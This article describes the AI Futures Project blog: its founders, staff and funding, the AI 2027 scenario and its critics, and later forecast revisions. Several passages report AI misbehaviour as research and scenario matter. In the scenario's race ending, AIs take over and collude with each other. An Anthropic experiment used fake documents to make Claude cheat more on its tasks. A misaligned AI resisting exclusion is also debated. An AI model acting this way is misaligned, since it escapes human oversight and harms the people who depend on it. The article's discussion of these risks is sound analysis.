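# The AI Futures Project blog: founding, authors, aims and reach

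## Who founded the blog, who writes it and what it is for

The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes a blog of the same name on Substack, a platform for email newsletters. The blog's subtitle is "Preparing for a world with AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can do. The first post appeared in April 2025, the same month the team released AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might become superintelligent within a few years. AI 2027 has its own website and a much larger audience than the blog. On the blog, the team explains and defends the scenario, revises its forecasts as evidence comes in and argues for policies. The blog has no paid tier; Reletter, a directory of newsletters, lists "only free issues".

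### From a 2021 post to a nonprofit

The project goes back to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a philosophy PhD to work at the research groups AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post about what he expected from AI over the next five years. Its predictions held up well. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write in *AI 2027* that it correctly predicted, among other things, chain-of-thought (models writing out intermediate steps before they answer), US controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, adds some misses. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and he expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Both assessments come from people with a stake in Kokotajlo's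 reputation, since Alexander was by then helping the team, but anyone can check them against the public post.

Kokotajlo had promised a sequel covering 2027 and beyond. OpenAI hired him in 2022, and Alexander attributes the delay to the limits the job placed on speculating in public. Kokotajlo himself says he stopped at 2026 because he lost his nerve. He quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024), because he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as he puts it in his profile for the AI Futures Project. When he left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. He also signed an open letter, with other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, calling for whistleblower protections at AI companies.

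He then founded a nonprofit to write the sequel. Its first tax return, which Siviq reproduces, lists its name as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc and its year of formation as 2024. The team began work on the scenario that summer. It wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games of around four hours in which 8 to 14 people play roles such as the US president, China or the head of the leading AI company. More than 100 people gave feedback.

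AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025, and the blog opened with a short post announcing it. Within weeks the team added an argument against training AGI in secret and an explainer on how quickly AI is improving at long tasks.

### What happens in AI 2027

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In early 2027 AI takes over coding entirely, which speeds up AI research. The resulting feedback loop (the "intelligence explosion") leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, by about the turn of 2028. China steals the weights of the leading American model, the file of numbers that makes it work, and stays nearly level. Both countries then cut corners on safety to keep up. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, people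 keep control, although Alexander expects that even a successfully aligned AI would by default leave power with a small group of technology executives and US officials. The team wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. It recommends neither ending and says its goal is "predictive accuracy."

"AI 2027" takes the year in its title from its authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. This happens when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, if someone gives a 10% chance to 2026, 25% to 2027 and 15% to 2028, and spreads the other half over the following decades, the mode is 2027 but the median is the end of 2028. The real forecasts had this shape. In a footnote to one of its first posts, the AI Futures Project gave medians for AI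 that codes at least as well as the best humans. Eli Lifland, the team's main forecaster, had December 2028. Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had October 2027. The average of three forecasters from the company FutureSearch was January 2032.

Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. According to Astral Codex Ten at the launch, the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, and also because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A scenario has to pick some course, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice, but anyone who saw only the title would have got an earlier date than the team's median. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website to correct this.

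### The people

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* credits the content of AI 2027 to Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo, the executive director, had written the earlier forecast and worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Lifland specialises in forecasting what AI will be able to do. He ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme in 2025 and second by late 2026, and he co-founded Sage, which builds interactive explainers about AI. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dean, then finishing a master's in computer science at Harvard, covers the production and use of AI chips.

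Jonas Vollmer was chief operating officer, responsible for communications and operations. He also gave feedback on the scenario and helped run the exercises and build the website. He had previously co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo used to work.

Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, was never on the staff. He volunteered part-time from October 2024, rewriting the team's material in a livelier style. After the launch he told Astral Codex Ten readers that he would probably do most of his AI writing on the project's blog "for a while". As of October 2026, the last post in its archive with his byline is dated 24 July 2025.

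Other writers filled the gap. Miles Kodama first appears in the blog's archive in September 2025, with a piece on the EU's code of practice for AI, and Alex Kastner in October, with one on how the head of an AI company could seize power. Kastner, who had recently finished a PhD in mathematics, describes himself as a contributor. Brendan Halstead, a mathematics student at MIT, joined in December 2025 as a co-author of the AI Futures Model, the team's interactive forecasting tool, and has co-written most of the forecast updates since. Among the guest writers, Steven Veld wrote about rival superhuman AIs competing for control, Nick Marsh wrote about early US policy, and Hamish Low and Joshua Turner worked with Dean on a forecast of Chinese chipmaking. In the blog's list of posts up to October 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who had reviewed AI 2027 before its release, is also credited with co-writing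 the team's second scenario.

The staff has changed more than the bylines suggest. The table compares the names on the nonprofit's website at four dates.

| | 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Jonas Vollmer | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lauren Mangla, Nicole Sanna | no | no | yes | yes |
| Miles Kodama | no | no | yes | no |
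| Brendan Halstead | no | no | no | yes |

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project still listed Vollmer as chief operating officer. By September its "core team" of seven no longer included him, and Mangla, the managing director, and Sanna, the chief of staff, had joined. Between them they now handle communications and operations, which had been Vollmer's work. The December list includes Halstead as a researcher and no longer includes Kodama, whose most recent byline is from August 2026. The four researchers who wrote AI 2027 have all stayed.

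### Aims, and a change of address

The AI Futures Project's opening post, *Our first project*, stated a mission "to help make AGI go well". The "natural focus" would be forecasting, though the team might also write about what it thought should be done. It wasn't sure what it would do next beyond answering critics of AI 2027.

In a funding appeal that spring, *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team*, Vollmer argued that many influential people were barely paying attention to AGI, and that the hundreds who were trying to make it go well often made avoidable mistakes because they lacked a detailed picture of the future. For example, they underrated what happens when a company uses a powerful AI internally before releasing it. Detailed scenarios were meant to help with both problems. Lifland addressed the first problem in August 2026 on the AI risk podcast AXRP, arguing in *Eli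 Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a story feels more real than an abstract argument and that more people read it to the end. To encourage disagreement, the team also offered $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

Vollmer's appeal listed "frequent posts" on the blog as a likely priority for the second half of 2025, covering forecast updates, policy ideas and results from the exercises. The team ended up publishing about two posts a month. The AI Futures Project's *Sitemap* lists 17 posts for 2025, and the team added 11 more between January and early October 2026.

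The blog's "About" text has changed less than its contents. In the early version, the AI Futures Project described itself as a small research nonprofit whose first big project was AI 2027, and promised "a variety of content relevant to preparing for AGI". The current version repeats that promise almost word for word and adds the interactive model and a second scenario, AI 2040. The new scenario is a significant addition because it sets out a course that the team recommends, whereas AI 2027 only tried to predict what would happen.

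The blog's address also changed, from blog.ai-futures.org to blog.aifutures.org. The AI Futures Project was still using the old address after its post of 12 February 2026, and its post of 2 April links to the new one, so the move happened between those dates. Links in older posts still use the old address.

### Money

Donations and grants pay for all of this. In 2024 the nonprofit took in $760,281, including $2,400 from running a scenario workshop, and spent $226,188. After AI 2027 came out, Vollmer sought between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to make up to five job offers and keep the nonprofit running through 2026. Small donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund gave $35,600. In September 2025, Vollmer reported on Manifund that the nonprofit had received a $1.44 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another $3.05 million from private donors.

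The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a higher figure of $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, the largest sum on its published list for that year. The difference consists of $500,000 that the fund promised only as a match for other people's donations and $95,000 that it had awarded earlier. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the money for the fund's 2025 round. By December 2026 the AI Futures Project named the fund and "a major individual donor", whom it did not identify, as its main sources of funding.

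While he was chief operating officer, Vollmer also helped to manage Macroscopic Ventures, which the nonprofit's website described as an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it gave away around $30 million in 2025, and its past investments include Anthropic's Series A and Series B, two early funding rounds. At the launch, Alexander cited the Anthropic investment as evidence that Vollmer's fund was good at forecasting AI. The investment is also a potential conflict of interest, since an investor in an AI company gains if people believe that AI will soon be very powerful. It is less clear how much this matters, since Vollmer did not write the forecasts and has no byline on the blog from June 2025 onwards. Several of the team's proposals would also restrict companies like Anthropic.

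### The vocabulary

Most of the blog's posts rely on a few terms. "Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, so "full automation of coding by mid-2028" is a timeline. "Takeoff" is the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. People disagree about how long it will last, and in AI 2027 it takes about a year. "Uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. With an uplift of 1.5, a team does in ten days what would otherwise take fifteen.

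Much of the evidence comes from METR, particularly its measure of "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. A model with a one-hour horizon at 80% succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, even if the model itself needs only a few minutes. In spring 2025 the blog put the best models between 15 minutes and an hour, with the figure doubling every three to seven months. Going from one hour to an eight-hour working day takes three doublings, which is 21 months if each takes seven months and nine months if each takes three.

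The blog's later forecasts use three milestones. An Automated Coder, or AC, is AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. (The 2025 posts used a slightly different milestone, the "superhuman coder".) A Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, is AI that the company would choose for research over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR might still be a mediocre lawyer, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, has to match the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead compared their forecasts over time in April 2026, they used TED-AI as their definition of AGI.

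## The first posts: explaining and defending AI 2027, April 2025 to January 2026

The blog began by explaining the team's forecasting method. METR had found that AI's time horizon on coding tasks was doubling about every seven months. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, published in April 2025, explained how Alexander and the team turned that trend into a forecast. They first asked why such a trend should exist. People don't have time horizons in this sense, since a good coder can write long programs as well as short ones. In METR's tests, people facing a hard task usually did better if they spent more time on it, while AI scores levelled off. The team attributed this to training. Companies train AI mostly on tasks that are quick to grade, such as predicting the next word, and an AI can't practise running a political campaign a billion times a day. People also learn from far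 fewer examples than AI does.

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. METR's rough threshold for AI that could transform the economy was a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Going from 15 minutes to 167 hours takes a little over nine doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, AI would reach the threshold in about five and a half years, in 2030. If each takes three and a half months, it would do so in late 2027.

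So the date depends mainly on which curve is right. METR noted that progress since 2024 looked faster than the long-run trend, but that the difference was hard to distinguish from noise. The faster progress might also be a one-off gain from companies starting to train AI for long tasks. The team gave more weight to a lasting speed-up. Someone who can plan, organise and learn new skills can apply those abilities to a project of any length, so going from one second to one day should take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, though both are roughly 100,000-fold increases. If so, each doubling in task length takes less time than the last, and growth is "superexponential".

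The team also replaced METR's single numbers with ranges from forecasters and specialists. Lifland's range for the time horizon a superhuman coder would need went up to 1,200 years because he wasn't sure how well METR's tests tracked real work. With a range that wide, the forecast depended a lot on judgement as well as on the trend.

Within days, according to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's newest models fit the faster curve. The fast trend continued, and in April 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. This is good evidence for the faster curve but weaker evidence on whether growth is superexponential. METR (2026) accepted that there was a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but warned that the team's newer model was highly sensitive to the shape of that growth, on which there was little data.

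### The case against secrecy

The next post, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, had been in Kokotajlo's drafts for a year. He guessed that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expected them to wait longer with AGI, for fear of a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to check whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned superhuman AI that this group believed was aligned. If it was aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power and could tell the AI to help them take over the government.

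Kokotajlo used to think that openness was more dangerous than secrecy because it would set off a race. He now thought that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would learn the companies' secrets anyway. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He still didn't want terrorists to get the weights, so he proposed that companies instead publish what their best internal systems could do and why they thought those systems were safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access.

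The Manhattan Project comparison applies better to foreign governments than to smaller American companies, which have no spy agencies and might learn a lot from these disclosures. Kokotajlo accepted that openness had drawbacks, and he was less confident in the specific proposals than in the argument. The AI Futures Project returned to the theme a few posts later in *Make The Prompt Public*.

### Answers to the first critics

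In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied to a batch of critics, some of whom had pointed to outside shocks. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that US tariffs could raise the cost of a cutting-edge data centre by 15–17%. The team replied that the computing power used for the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 17% is about six weeks' growth. Another writer imagined a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests all slowing AI down, and the team agreed that this could happen. If three independent shocks each have a 30% chance, the chance of at least one is about 66%. A story built from the most likely next steps still leaves out all three, because each is unlikely on its own. This is partly why the team's medians were later than 2027.

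In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms also noted that the story moves faster than its authors expected. He predicted several close competitors rather than a single leader like OpenBrain. The team replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that even a short lead becomes a large gap in ability during an intelligence explosion.

Steve Newman raised an objection that was harder to answer, based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast. By Newman's reckoning, AI 2027 has AI research going about 250 times faster, so a single bottleneck like that would make its forecast impossible. The team endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's reply that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything they do, no task is left that only people can do, and the serious bottleneck is computing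 power for experiments. Greenblatt thought much better research judgement might make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful, though he acknowledged that this was an extrapolation far beyond the human range.

Others doubted that doing well on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, would carry over to real work. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained argued that specialist companies would withhold data that AI needed, and that 80% reliability was far too low for many uses. Lifland replied that the forecast already included an estimate of this gap. It did, but the critic had complained that it left out several of the gap's causes. Anton Leicht thought that investors would stop funding AI companies unless the companies released successful products. The team expected private demonstrations to sustain investment for the year or so that the explosion would take.

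The team conceded points to two critics. Peter Johnson showed that the superexponential version of the forecast produced AGI within a few years from almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus". The team admitted that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty" way and should say more clearly how much the result depended on it, but said that a separate forecast had influenced its views more. Wei Dai asked why the misaligned AI in the slowdown ending lets people shut it out of its shared memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and suggested that the AI might be brilliant at research but poor at corporate politics.

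The team also took bets. One critic bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028.

### Why America Wins

Many readers thought that AI 2027 underrated China, which stays three to six months behind the US in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* answered that computing power would decide the race. The team estimated that the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. But the American chips are split among companies, which narrows the lead. If China put 10% of the world's advanced AI chips into one national project, the leading American company, with 15–20%, would have 1.5 to 2 times as many.

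The team didn't think Chinese talent could make up for a shortage of chips. In its model, multiplying the research workforce by 1,000 made progress only 25 times faster, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The team expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, or by the late 2030s if the US enforced its export controls properly. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s. It would have preferred an agreement between the two countries to a race.

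The forecast has held up fairly well so far. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, and in late 2026 they were some months behind the strongest American models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander later estimated that America had ten times as much computing power as China, compared with five times in the original post, and that its advantage was growing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, also treats chips as the most important factor, though Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese rivals.

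The team assumed that the US would continue to enforce export controls poorly, and urged it to do better. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* said the government had instead been relaxing the controls, which would make even the team's cautious assumption too optimistic. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that computing power may matter less for building a good model than for using it widely, since even American companies spend only a fraction of their computing power on training frontier models.

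### Could the scenario cause what it warns about?

Some readers thought the team shouldn't have published AI 2027. AI learns from text on the internet, so an AI that reads many stories about evil superintelligences might conclude that superintelligences behave that way. The team replied in July 2025 with *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

Its main argument was that later training matters more than the text a model first learns to predict. Companies next reward the model for being helpful and honest, and then for solving hard problems. Claude, for example, behaves like the assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator. The team expected problem-solving training to grow and worried more about that stage, because it could teach an AI to succeed at all costs.

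The best evidence on the other side was an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained one version of Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks. That version did cheat more, but most of the effect disappeared after ordinary training in good behaviour, and the documents had been far more prominent than a story on the internet would be. The team added that one more scenario makes very little difference, and that companies can leave such stories out of the training data if they turn out to matter.

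One reader commented that an AI might still imitate characters from its training text in situations that later training didn't cover. The good behaviour of today's chatbots is weak evidence against this, since a superintelligence would face many such situations.

 

### The dispute with "AI as Normal Technology"

The Knight Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the same month as AI 2027. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that new AI methods may arrive suddenly, but companies then have to build products with them, and people and organisations have to change how they work. In the past this took decades. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings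 and production lines around it.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases. It had looked accurate in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that even chatbots were spreading unusually fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

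On this view, the risks look more manageable, because organisations that adopt AI gradually will notice bad behaviour in minor uses before they trust it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk and relied on controls such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much depends on chance.

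Alexander replied in July 2025 with the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious adopters, but the boldest would determine how fast AI spread. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis tools, but in one survey 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These surveys count anyone who uses AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised such measures for ignoring how much people use it. Alexander answered that hours of use are a poor measure too, since a White House aide could get a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in one session.

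More importantly, Alexander argued that AI 2027 depends on only the AI companies, the government and the military adopting AI quickly. The companies are skilled at using AI and face little regulation. If AI automates their research, they could have superintelligence before most of the economy has caught up, and could then use it to get around the remaining obstacles. He expected this loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, to start within two to ten years.

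Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can learn so much without slow contact with the real world. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades. Alexander replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the limit is how many examples current AI needs, and that number could fall. He also saw no reason why human ability should be the ceiling, since better people and methods have repeatedly overtaken the best human forecasters. A reader objected in the comments that improvements in human performance tend to be small and shrinking, which makes them a poor model for runaway growth. That is a fair criticism of the analogy, but the argument about automated research doesn't depend on it.

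Alexander agreed that ordinary controls would help while AI was near human level, but expected them to fail against much more capable AI. He also rejected the label "speculative" for AI risk, arguing that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that in early March 2020 predictions of a global covid pandemic still rested on unproven assumptions.

The two sides were closer on the near future. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and failed. In November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* set out eleven points of agreement, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini first drafted from conversations with both sides. The first two are that AI is a normal technology before "strong AGI", and that it would stop being one if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Both are close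 to true by definition, because the article defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply.

Both sides thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems, that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

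They also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI wouldn't be discovering new science on its own by then. The second expectation was too cautious. By autumn 2026 AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, sometimes with no human input. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland had only just come to agree with the first. Their medians for strong AGI were then 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, two to four years later than in April.

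The long-run disagreement remained. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his mind if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

### Autumn and winter posts

From September 2025 the blog turned more to policy and to possibilities that AI 2027 had left out. Kodama called the EU's code of practice for frontier AI "surprisingly thoughtful", although he thought only the US could make the world ready for AGI. In October Kastner described how the head of an AI company could quietly take over the world, which doesn't quite happen in AI 2027. A week later Turner and Kokotajlo asked people who propose AI policies to test their proposals against concrete scenarios.

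Marsh's December post was more modest about policy. He found the near-term choices facing the US confusing and made only two recommendations. In January 2026, Veld asked what happens when superhuman AIs compete for control. AI 2027 had touched on this in its race ending, where the American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other instead of defending their own sides.

### What the posts take for granted

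Nearly all of these posts assume that AGI may come soon, that AI can automate AI research, and that misaligned AI and concentrated power are both grave dangers. The assumption about research matters most, because without it China has time to build its own chips, investors to lose patience, and the rest of society to adapt. The AI Futures Project devoted a post to the subject in the first half of 2025, a thought experiment about slow corporations. Newman, Leicht, and Narayanan and Kapoor all disagree with the team about this assumption, though for different reasons.

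Critics who share the fear of concentrated power don't always agree on the remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting AI to a few companies or governments would concentrate power, so they favour making it widely available and strengthening society's defences. Alexander objected that if every AI is misaligned, giving defenders one doesn't help. Kokotajlo's position on secrecy is between the two. He wants the public to know what the most powerful systems can do, but he doesn't want everyone to have a copy.

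Narayanan and Kapoor accept that automated research could decide the argument. In a footnote to the joint piece in Asterisk, they say their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

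## How the blog revised its forecasts, December 2025 to November 2026

In June 2025 another critic of the superexponential curve, a physicist who blogs as titotal, published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's dates. In the model's superexponential version, each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many such doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so if the first takes four and a half months, then in under four years AI can do tasks of any length. This is why the starting point hardly matters, as Peter Johnson had found. titotal also found that the curve fit past progress badly, and that a graph the team had circulated didn't show an actual run of the model.

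Lifland replied for the team. He accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he still thought it was useful for forecasting. With his inputs, the model had forecast the superhuman coder for December 2028, but his own median had been 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws he hadn't noticed. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked closer to the truth.

### The AI Futures Model

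In December 2025 the team released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which anyone can run online with their own numbers. It has three stages:

- **Automating coding.** The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. METR's time horizon trend determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. As AI takes over more coding, researchers can run experiments sooner, which speeds up progress.
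- **Automating research judgement.** AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, which the team calls "research taste". This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher.
- **The intelligence explosion.** Better AI researchers build better AI, but new ideas get harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, progress keeps accelerating even without more computing power. If not, it slows down again.

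The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, mainly because of the assumption that AI would speed up research much less before that point. This assumption became important in November 2026.

Some journalists took the new dates to mean that the team had postponed a firm prediction of AGI in 2027. In January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland clarified that they had never been confident in 2027, and that the gap of three to five years was between two models, not between their own forecasts. Lifland's median, for example, went from 2030 for the superhuman coder to early 2032 for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone.

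The table shows the authors' own medians. Only rows for the same milestone are comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | – | – |
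| November 2026 | SAR | during 2027 | during 2027 | during 2027 |

### Grading AI 2027

Another way to forecast is to stretch the timeline of AI 2027, assuming that events follow roughly the same course but more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

In AI 2027, takeoff lasts from January to December 2027, 21 to 32 months after the scenario came out in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 and 32 months become about 32 and 49, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it adjusted the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. In July it raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which gives August 2027 to late 2028 without the slowdown adjustment.

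The 65% is an average of very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue hit about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as on the team's original graph, which contained an error.

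AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind AI 2027's prediction, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. One critic complained that the speed-up was only 17% of what the team had predicted, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. That is a serious problem for the method, since the speed-up drives the scenario's intelligence explosion. A team member answered that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken AI 2027's prediction, which is at least evidence that people find the models useful.

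### Shorter timelines in April and August

By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Both shortened their estimates of the doubling time, previously five and a half months, because METR had revised its time horizon tests and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend.

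Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each takes four months, so a sizeable part of his shift came from a judgement about one model. The team gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research even sooner. Its medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier as well.

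In June the blog published a forecast of Chinese chipmaking, which is more relevant to the race between the US and China than to these dates.

The August update changed the method more than the dates. The team had become unhappy with time horizons because it wasn't clear what horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate uplift minus 1. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution.

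Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall median was earlier, November 2027, because he also used the full AI Futures Model, in which the doublings get shorter as AI automates more of the work.

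The starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. An earlier METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR considered this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. If 1.04 were right and the other two guesses stayed the same, the simple calculation would give spring 2030.

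The team's third method, besides time horizons and uplift, used revenue. AI companies' revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The team extrapolated this trend to the revenue it expected a company with an Automated Coder to have. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the methods aren't independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

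The forecasters remained very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, and a 10% chance that it wouldn't arrive until after October 2070. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, down from the model's 70%. From August, the forecasters assumed that AI would advance as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

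### METR's report on Anthropic

Less than three months later, the blog changed its forecasts much more because of new evidence from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of this acceleration.

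Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR's headline estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR suggested that the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

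Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points most open to dispute, though the redactions don't show that the public case is exaggerated.

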